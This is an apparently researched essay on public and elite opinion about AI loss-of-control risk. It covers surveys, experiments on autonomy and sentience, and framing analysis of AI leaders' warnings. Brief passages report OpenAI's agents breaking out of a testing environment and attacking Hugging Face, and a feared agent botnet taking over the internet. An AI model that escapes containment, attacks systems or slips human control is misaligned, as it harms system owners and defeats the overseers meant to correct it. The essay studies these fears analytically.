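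Confidential answers aren't always more honest. A respondent who will never have to act on an estimate can give a dramatic one without consequences, whereas a legislator who votes to pause AI development may lose donors. To measure how much officials hold back, researchers could randomly assign congressional staff to answer either anonymously or on the record, then compare the two groups' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI.

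## Does AI seem more threatening when it appears to have a mind of its own?

In CBS News' September 2026 poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A model that acts on its own may seem to have a mind, which can mean two different things. An AI might act on its own aims instead of just following orders, or it might have experiences, such as seeing, enjoying or suffering. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls the first autonomy, the capacity to self-govern, and the second sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

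An AI could threaten human control without having feelings, or have feelings without being a threat. A shop's pricing program might learn to keep prices high by copying a rival's, without being told to and without feeling anything. A mouse presumably feels pain, but people don't expect mice to take control from them.

People tend to associate sentience with autonomy. The first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which robots rebelled against humanity, and fictional machines since then have often had both feelings and independence. Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people became more likely to attribute sentience to things after watching them move around a screen as if they had a goal.

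### Why loss of control requires neither

An AI with its own aims would understandably frighten people, since it might refuse an order or treat them as obstacles. The reasons to fear an AI with experiences are less direct. People may assume that anything able to suffer would resist being switched off or resent those who put it to work. Such an AI could also disturb people who feel safe, because it would have something they thought only living creatures had. Talk of AI as humanity's successor might provoke the same unease.

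People could lose control of an AI that had no feelings or wants. None of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out involves feelings. The closest is a propensity to undermine human control, which is only a tendency to behave in a certain way and can come from faulty training or a careless instruction. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without wanting anything, and its author may be unable to stop it. In the gradual scenarios, people lose control by handing over too many decisions to systems that do exactly as they're told.

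People who think AI must have a mind to be dangerous may therefore feel safe for the wrong reason. A few of those who told Rethink Priorities why they rejected the extinction statement thought AI was harmless because it lacked feelings, intelligence or independence. Of these, only a lack of intelligence would offer much protection, and only for as long as AI remained unintelligent.

### What researchers and the public think about AI with experiences

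Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to AI researchers and the American public in May 2024. They recruited 825 US adults through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They also emailed a random selection of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2022. They told the researchers only that the survey was about AI, which should have limited the overrepresentation of people with strong views on machine consciousness. Of the researchers who received an invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part.

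The survey's respondents read that subjective experience meant being able to experience the world "from a single point of view", through perceptions and through feelings such as pleasure and pain, and that there would be "something it is like" to be an AI with subjective experience. The definition doesn't mention independence or disobedience, so in principle it separates having experiences from having aims.

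The median researcher put the chance that such an AI already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%, respectively. Each person then rated seven statements chosen at random from a set of 14 about the risks and rules, so each figure below comes from about 380 members of the public and 260 researchers.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
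|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |
| It would be able to behave more morally towards humanity | 38% | 24% | 31% | 34% |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |

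*The statements are paraphrases. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.*

The 59% and 46% in the first row don't show how dangerous people think AI is. Someone who thinks today's AI is harmless, and that a sentient one would be slightly less harmless, would agree with the statement. The statement also doesn't say why having experiences would make AI more dangerous. Some respondents may have imagined an AI that hates people, while others may have reasoned that any AI able to feel would be far more advanced in other ways.

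The public was about twice as likely to agree that AI with experiences would be more dangerous as to agree that governments should ban it. Most researchers opposed a ban, but 78% of researchers and 70% of the public rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. Researchers were evenly split on whether governments should regulate them now, perhaps because the median researcher thought it almost certain that no such AI existed yet.

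In another part of the survey, most of the public and most researchers seemed to accept that an AI could become powerful without having experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI would need experiences to do as well as a skilled human. Three-quarters of the public and 86% of researchers said an AI would not need experiences to accumulate vast wealth, and 61% of the public and 76% of researchers said the same of running a political campaign. Money and political influence are two of the more obvious ways for an AI to gain power over people. However, 61% of the public thought an AI would need experiences to be a fair judge, compared with 33% of researchers.

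Beliefs about AI's experiences could still affect human control indirectly, by changing how people treat it. When respondents imagined an AI that they were confident had experiences, 48% of the public and 57% of researchers agreed that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment. Such a law could make it illegal to switch the AI off, if that counted as harm. And 33% of the public and 29% of researchers agreed that the AI should be free to act without being under the control of others, though majorities of both groups disagreed. Granting it that freedom would mean deliberately giving up control out of respect for the machine.

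### Sentient AI in the AIMS surveys

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running source on this subject. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, began it in 2021 and uses it to ask US adults repeatedly about AI's mental abilities, its moral standing and the threat it poses. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a 2025 wave, but the newest wave with published results appears to be from November and December 2024.

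In 2021, 69% of respondents thought AI might harm people in the United States, 65% thought it might harm future generations, and 51% thought it might harm them personally. These perceptions of harm had increased by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). But a supplementary AIMS survey in 2023 put support at about 70%, so two surveys by the same institute in the same year differed by about as much as the main survey changed in three years. The institute advises caution about its trends.

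Most supporters of a ban weren't reacting to a sentient AI they thought already existed. In the 2024 wave, 17% believed that sentient AI existed, 45% didn't and 38% weren't sure.

It is also hard to tell what respondents wanted to prevent. In the 2023 supplement, 72% backed a global ban on robot–human hybrids, 71% on AI-enhanced humans, and 63% on AI smarter than humans. AI smarter than humans seems the most likely of the three to escape human control, yet banning it had the least support. The Sentience Institute suggests people may be protecting qualities they see as distinctly human, and may also fear that such machines would supersede human control. But it acknowledges they may simply see all advanced AI as risky.

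People who support a ban on sentient AI could be motivated by fear, compassion or both. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create artificial experiences, because it could create new forms of suffering. In the 2023 supplement, 68% agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models that develop the capacity to suffer.

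People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised these figures too. In the supplement, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposing it. The two figures total 108%, so some people seem to have agreed with whichever version they read.

The choice of panel partly explains why AIMS found majorities for a ban and Dreksler and colleagues did not. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and 1,510 from Prolific. Support for a ban was 66% in the first sample and 57% in the Prolific sample, which also saw AI as less threatening. Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and more used to AI, with 64% having talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample. But the measured differences in demographics and AI experience did not account for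 the lower perceived threat. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that Prolific results would be hard to correct by weighting.

The Ipsos sample matches the census more closely, but it isn't a probability sample either. Still, the comparison suggests that the share who thought AI with experiences more dangerous might have been higher than 59% in a sample that better resembled the country.

Even among Prolific participants, AIMS found 57% support for a ban, while Dreksler and colleagues found 31%. Part of the gap may arise because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, but removing everyone who was neutral or unsure from the other survey would raise its figure to only about 43%. Wording probably explains much of the rest. "Sentient AI" may remind people of films, whereas Dreksler and colleagues used a drier term, defined it, and offered milder policies in the same set of statements.

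### Experiments with disobedient robots

None of these surveys can show that appearing to have a mind *makes* AI seem threatening. In the AIMS data, people who see more risk in AI are more likely to support bans, but a general distrust of technology could cause both opinions. An experiment can isolate the effect by giving similar people different descriptions of a machine.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. They then measured *realistic* threats, which are to jobs, resources and safety, and *identity* threats, which are to what makes humans distinct. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace or injure him feels a realistic threat,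 while a poet who is dismayed that a machine can write poems feels an identity threat, even if she earns nothing from her own.

Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. This was an experimental effect, produced by changing what viewers believed about a few robots.

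The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to study why attitudes worsened. Both kinds of threat seemed to contribute, though realistic threats were often more important. This finding is weaker than the main result because the researchers measured the two threats but didn't vary them separately. A viewer who disliked the robots for some other reason might have rated them as a threat to jobs to express that dislike.

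The "autonomous" robots also differed from the others in two ways: they acted by themselves and they could ignore orders. A machine can do the first without the second, like a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route but stops on command. Viewers may have objected mainly to the disobedience, in which case the experiment is better evidence of a fear of losing control than of a fear of independent machines.

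Other evidence suggests that robots can make people uneasy about human identity. In a paper on social robots, Ferrari describes an analysis of comments from 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that the robots' presence would threaten human relations and identity. The comments don't show whether the robots' looks, independence or apparent feelings caused these fears.

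### Do the results apply to chatbots and agents?

The closest test comes from Pauketat, Shank and colleagues. In four experiments, 2,702 participants read short descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, rather than watching videos of robots. This separates the belief that an AI is autonomous from the belief that it is sentient, which usually occur together. If readers of the "autonomous" version feel more threatened than readers of the "neither" version, the difference can't be due to a claim that the AI has feelings.

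Autonomy increased the perceived threat of AI in general more than sentience did, and sentience's effect on threat was inconsistent. Sentience had a stronger effect than autonomy on whether people thought the AI had a mind and whether they thought AI deserved moral consideration. So the 2017 finding about independent machines seems to extend beyond robots, at least to an AI that people only read about.

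Sentience has an inconsistent effect on how threatening AI seems, yet 59% of respondents told Dreksler and colleagues that AI with experiences would be more dangerous. One reason may be that the survey asked people to compare AI with and without experiences directly, which invites them to look for a difference. People may also have assumed that an AI with experiences would act on aims of its own, and feared it for that reason. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous, and that this effect was stronger than the effect of describing an AI as autonomous on how sentient it seemed.

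People who use a real chatbot get no such description. They may infer feelings from its friendly tone, or from articles that say an AI "wants" something, and then see it make a silly mistake. A chatbot has no body, so it might seem less of a threat to physical safety than a robot. But it could be a greater threat to human distinctiveness, because it does things with language that people long thought only humans could do.

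Agents are closer to the robots in the video because they take actions and can exceed their instructions. In 2017 viewers had only the researchers' claim that a machine could disregard commands. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, people could read about a real case. The experiments took place before then, so they can't show how much more threatening people find a real incident than an invented one.

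Feeling more threatened also doesn't always change what people want governments to do. The robot video increased opposition to robotics research, but describing an AI as autonomous had no effect on policy preferences. Perhaps disobedience alarms people more than independence does. It may also be hard to increase support for regulation when, as in AIMS, about seven in ten people already back rules that would slow AI down.

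## How do AI company leaders describe the threat?

On 30 November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits on the technology they sell. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, made his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main rival. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed a few hours later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

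Amodei warned of a different danger than Altman and Brockman did. Amodei wrote that with the right choices, developers could make the risks "very small". Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even an AI perfectly aligned with human intentions if it were far beyond their understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If Altman and Brockman are right, a company could do everything Amodei recommends and still lose control of its AI.

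### Reading a warning as a frame

A frame is the problem, cause, judgement and remedy that someone selects when describing an issue, under a scheme the media scholar Robert Entman set out in 1993. Suppose two mayors speak after a flood. One blames the rain, calls it bad luck and proposes a higher wall. The other blames houses built on the flood plain, calls that greed and proposes a building ban. Neither has to say anything false, but their listeners will want different remedies.

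To study many statements, researchers write rules for recognising each element and have at least two people apply them separately. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and record whether loss of control is the main problem in each. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the statements, but since each says yes 30% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

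(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Many researchers would find that too low and rewrite the rules.

### One sentence from 2023, one essay from 2026

Most Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 when Rethink Priorities asked them about it. The statement is short enough to code in full for its problem, cause, judgement and remedy. The problem is "the risk of extinction from AI". The statement gives no cause, so a reader can imagine a terrorist with an engineered virus or a machine that resists shutdown. The judgement is a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The remedy is "mitigating" the risk as a "global priority", which commits nobody to any particular action.

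In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Because the statement left out the cause and the remedy, people who would have argued about both could also sign it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta", according to the organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

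The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". This went further than the statement's signatories, who had only asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names threats that the statement did not specify: loss of control, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Two developments changed his mind about the speed of AI development: recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

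| Element | Statement of May 2023 | Amodei, September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Human extinction | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | People losing control of the future |
| Cause | None given | AI that speeds up its own development, misaligned agents, commercial competition | AI too far beyond human understanding |
| Judgement | Belongs with pandemics and nuclear war | Building AI too fast is reckless, but not building it forgoes cures and may leave it to authoritarian powers | Building smarter AI is imperative, but never building superintelligence is better than giving up control |
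| Remedy | Unspecified | Outside evaluators inside companies, then limits agreed among democracies, then global coordination | Adjustable limits on how far AI surpasses people, with proof of safeguards at each threshold |

Coders could disagree even about a text this explicit. Amodei writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks "more acute". One coder might record competition as a cause, and another as something that only worsens a technical problem. The choice matters because companies would address competition through agreements with each other, but a purely technical problem through research.

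Amodei's view of a pause is even harder to code. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet the last of the four levels in the September essay's plan for dealing with China is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that bound everyone. His answer would show whether he rejects a pause because others won't join or because he thinks the benefits are worth the remaining risk, a difference that the code "opposes a pause" doesn't capture.

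### From extinction to control

The 2023 statement was only about extinction, but the leaders' statements from late 2026 are mainly about control. Some of their staff are blunter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

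When AI company leaders talk about control, they can mean control by people in general or by particular people. In a post on 14 September, Altman warned of two very bad outcomes: AI taking control of the future away from humanity, and one person or company gaining too much power. An off switch would help with the first outcome but not with the concentration of power.

OpenAI's remedy requires a way to measure a model's capability. The company suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, and combining it with other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure about each next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a better model scores lower. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity can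 rank models against each other, but it is an odd way to compare them with people, since a wise person might be bad at guessing the next word of a web page. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### A race that must be won

In the race frame, the problem is instead that a rival might build advanced AI first. On this view, the remedy is to stay ahead, and caution adds to the danger. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in Ireland after Amodei's September essay.

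Amodei also describes AI development as a race. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. The race also shapes what he says about autonomy. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda as entirely illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own people. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries, though ordinary people in those countries would presumably disagree.

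The New Indian Express points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much winning is worth, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. There are four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

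The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei assumes the fourth outcome and proposes the wrong remedy. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it believes a catastrophe would be very harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Showing Beijing evidence about accidents would then be more useful than export controls. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, and a laggard without chips can't sprint very fast whatever it believes.

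In China, talk of a race undermined talk of safety. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### A tool, a manager or a successor

Some leaders describe AI as a tool that people can control if they choose to. This framing became more prominent in November 2026, after the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

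Amodei replied that handing *governance* to AI was a terrible idea, but that he had mixed views on letting it carry out specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans.

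He has a point about the slogans, because a company can call its product a tool and still sell agents that work for hours without anyone checking them. But his distinction between governance and tasks is less clear than it looks. Deciding which patients get a scarce drug is both a task for a hospital's software and a small act of governance.

A few prominent people in AI have gone much further and described AI as humanity's successor. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recounts hearing Google co-founder Larry Page argue at a party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method known as reinforcement learning, is better known as a researcher than as a company leader. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that succession from humans to AI was inevitable and that people should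 prepare for it instead of resisting it.

Of the four elements, Page and Sutton share the forecast with people who fear a takeover, but they judge the outcome differently and so propose no remedy. Because the forecast is the same, it is easy to mistake a prediction for an endorsement. Elon Musk, for example, has said for over a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", but he has also backed technology that connects brains to computers so that humans can keep an advantage. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety. He added that they "don't always think it's good", though some do.

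### The leaders who are not alarmed

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has disagreed with both for years about the threat from AI. In 2019, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Animals acquired it by competing for survival, but nobody has to build it into a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to rebel out of pride or resentment, but a weaker one to the argument that people could lose control of a system with no wants at all. OpenAI's agents, for example, presumably had no instinct to dominate when they attacked Hugging Face.

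Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that companies that want to develop AI safely should do it in the open, where others can check their work. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called people who "drum up" doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". By July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, though he conceded that it would raise new safety concerns. He proposed spreading the technology widely to counter the concentration of power. That would help prevent a single company from dominating, but it would also make a dangerous system harder to recall.

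These men run or have worked for companies that would gain from fewer restrictions. The same kind of interest could lead Amodei to exaggerate the danger, so knowing each side's interests isn't enough to tell which is right.

### How the warnings changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, but most heads of AI companies didn't. Amodei still thinks a pause then "made little sense", because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He wrote in September that studying the dangers of AI on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

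The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence asked for much more than the 2023 statement on extinction risk. It sought a ban until there was broad scientific agreement that the technology would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. A person can consistently consider extinction risk a priority and oppose a ban, but the signatures suggest that leaders are more willing to acknowledge the risk than to support a remedy that would restrict their companies.

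Amodei warned in his January essay of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But he also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI's risks in "a quasi-religious way". The blogger thezvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei and made him look like the sensible middle. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei put part of the blame on slow politics, which he compared to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

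In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay borrowed the phrase and linked to the letter, so on this point a chief executive was following the employees' lead.

Other leaders quickly agreed with the essay in general terms. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but added that a handful of companies must not control AI. Unlike Amodei, Altman saw no need for companies to wait for an exemption from competition law before acting.

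By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Under his proposals, regulators could also block the training of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he didn't propose values for those levels.

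Many changes between 2023 and 2026 could explain why Amodei came to favour slowing down. The models became far more capable, and the Hugging Face attack gave him a real incident to point to. His company also moved from the middle of the field to the front. He admits that a company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, an argument that also serves his company's interests.

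### Do warnings pay?

Critics accuse the leaders of warning about AI out of self-interest. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways the warnings supposedly benefit them. Talk of existential risk makes the technology sound powerful. It gives executives a large say in policy by implying, in one critic's paraphrase, that "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". It also lets companies appear to welcome regulation of future machines while avoiding rules about copyright, surveillance or pay.

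These accusations need different evidence. If AI leaders issue warnings to win investment, the warnings should attract investors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic prepared to sell its shares to the public while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and that it boasted of a market worth $30 trillion. But alarming talk can also backfire. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI is feeding a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

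The details of the proposed rules are better evidence than fearful speeches of whether AI company leaders want regulation that favours them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would burden newcomers and protect Anthropic. LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, have made similar complaints. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries tend to capture the regulation meant to restrain them.

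Parts of Amodei's November proposal don't fit this theory well. His rules would apply only to frontier companies, not smaller ones. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. These provisions don't refute the theory, because a newcomer that caught up with Anthropic would face the same rules, probably with less money to meet them. Anthropic would also keep its lead if every company slowed down equally.

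*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separately tests the claims behind the accusation that warnings distract from present harms. One claim is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the concern. Another claim is that such talk lets executives dominate policy discussions, but executives of large companies tend to be prominent anyway. The paper concedes that a warning could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

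By that standard, the 2023 statement was abstract enough to distract people, though it didn't play anything down. The September 2026 essay is a poor example of distraction because it discusses an attack that had already happened and warns about jobs. Experiments would have to test whether warnings draw the public's attention away from other harms.

If frightening people were reliably good for business, more companies would presumably do it. *Unmitigated?* estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but few companies of any kind mentioned misalignment. Most of the 1,000 don't sell AI, so they have little to gain from making it sound powerful. A comparison between AI developers is more useful, and they disagree with each other. Meta's executives, for example, did not sign the 2023 statement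 on extinction risk from AI. A theory that AI companies issue warnings for profit has to explain why doing so would be profitable for Anthropic but not for Meta.

People can easily misjudge warnings in hindsight. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) treats this as a failed prediction and observes that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". That doesn't settle whether OpenAI's narrower fears were excessive.

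### What a delay can prove

Some companies have also slowed their own work. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and cancelled a release. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

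A company's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a delay costs a company *c* and earns it *b* in goodwill, and a sincere company also values the added safety at *s*. An insincere company delays if *b* is greater than *c*, and a sincere one delays if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. The delay therefore distinguishes the two only if *c* is between *b* and *b* + *s*.

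Nobody outside Anthropic knows these amounts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that no outsider had seen the company's original schedule or can confirm the new one. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The company kept releasing products as usual.

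The prospectus is some of the better evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors, but it doesn't establish the motive. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that cared only about money would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, and a company unconcerned about human extinction would still stop its agents from hacking other people's computers.

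According to Diario TI, which is again relaying the company's own account, Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including people who led capabilities work. These transfers may be more telling than a changed date because they slow the company's progress whether or not journalists write about them.

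Announcing such a delay is a reason to take a company's fears more seriously, but it is far from proof of sincerity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the company is sincere, and thinks that 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would make the announcement. After hearing it, she should be about 67% confident that the company is sincere (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The announcement also doesn't show whether the fears are accurate, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

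People who share Amodei's fears often find his measures too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and would pause research as soon as possible to seek a deal with China. According to thezvi, the promise of employee-like access for evaluators has also fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A leader who proposes weak measures may still be sincere, since someone who fears an authoritarian victory might keep racing because of that fear.

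Karpf makes the more useful objection that Amodei's concern, even if genuine, is no reason to let the AI industry regulate itself. A sincere executive can still be wrong about how much risk other people should bear.

### How lists of quotations mislead

Mills' report on Anthropic includes several of Amodei's past remarks, which make different kinds of claims when read individually. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he recommended giving some decisions to AI, saying that "we really want to turn it over" when lives or safety are at stake. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects in laboratories and that "they'll be ordering humans" around. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI distributes resources, perhaps in a way "derived from human values". He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons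 might be needed if adversaries deployed them first.

Mills included Amodei's remark that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans made worse decisions. But the headline was about "surrendering human free will", and together the quotations look like a plan to put machines in charge. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. His reply was selective too, since, as The Straits Times points out, it didn't address the earlier remarks. The newspaper also sets his wish for limits on self-improvement beside Anthropic's statement to investors, in its prospectus, that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

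Lists of warnings can't show how common concern is among elites. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), researchers searched for statements by senior figures in both countries using terms such as "existential risk". The paper says that it included statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not aim to describe the debate about how plausible those risks are. The statements show that some influential people in both countries are concerned. Treating them as a sample of elite opinion would make it seem that nearly everyone was worried, because the search left out those who weren't.

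A systematic content analysis avoids this by choosing the texts before anyone knows what is in them. The nearest examples cover company filings and news. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) coded 444 sentences about AI risk from American companies' annual reports, including those of 20 companies chosen at random and 20 others that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control alongside hopes for healthcare. That overview says there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people talk about AI. No comparable study of what company leaders themselves have said since 2023 seems to exist.

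Such a study would need a fixed list of leaders, including the unworried ones, and everything they said in public over a set period, with investor calls given the same weight as essays. Researchers could then report how often each leader mentions losing control, and to whom. A list of quotations can hide differences in frequency, because an executive who raises the subject in 100 of 200 speeches and one who raises it in three can each supply three alarming quotations.

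## Do the leaders' warnings change what the public believes?

People who have just read alarming news about AI are somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but researchers measured this effect only minutes after the reading. It is much harder to tell whether warnings from Amodei, Altman and other company leaders have changed American opinion. Changes in polls over the period of their warnings could also reflect hacking by AI agents, layoffs and fights over data centres, and no experiment seems to have tested whether it matters who gives the warning.

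### What alarming headlines do

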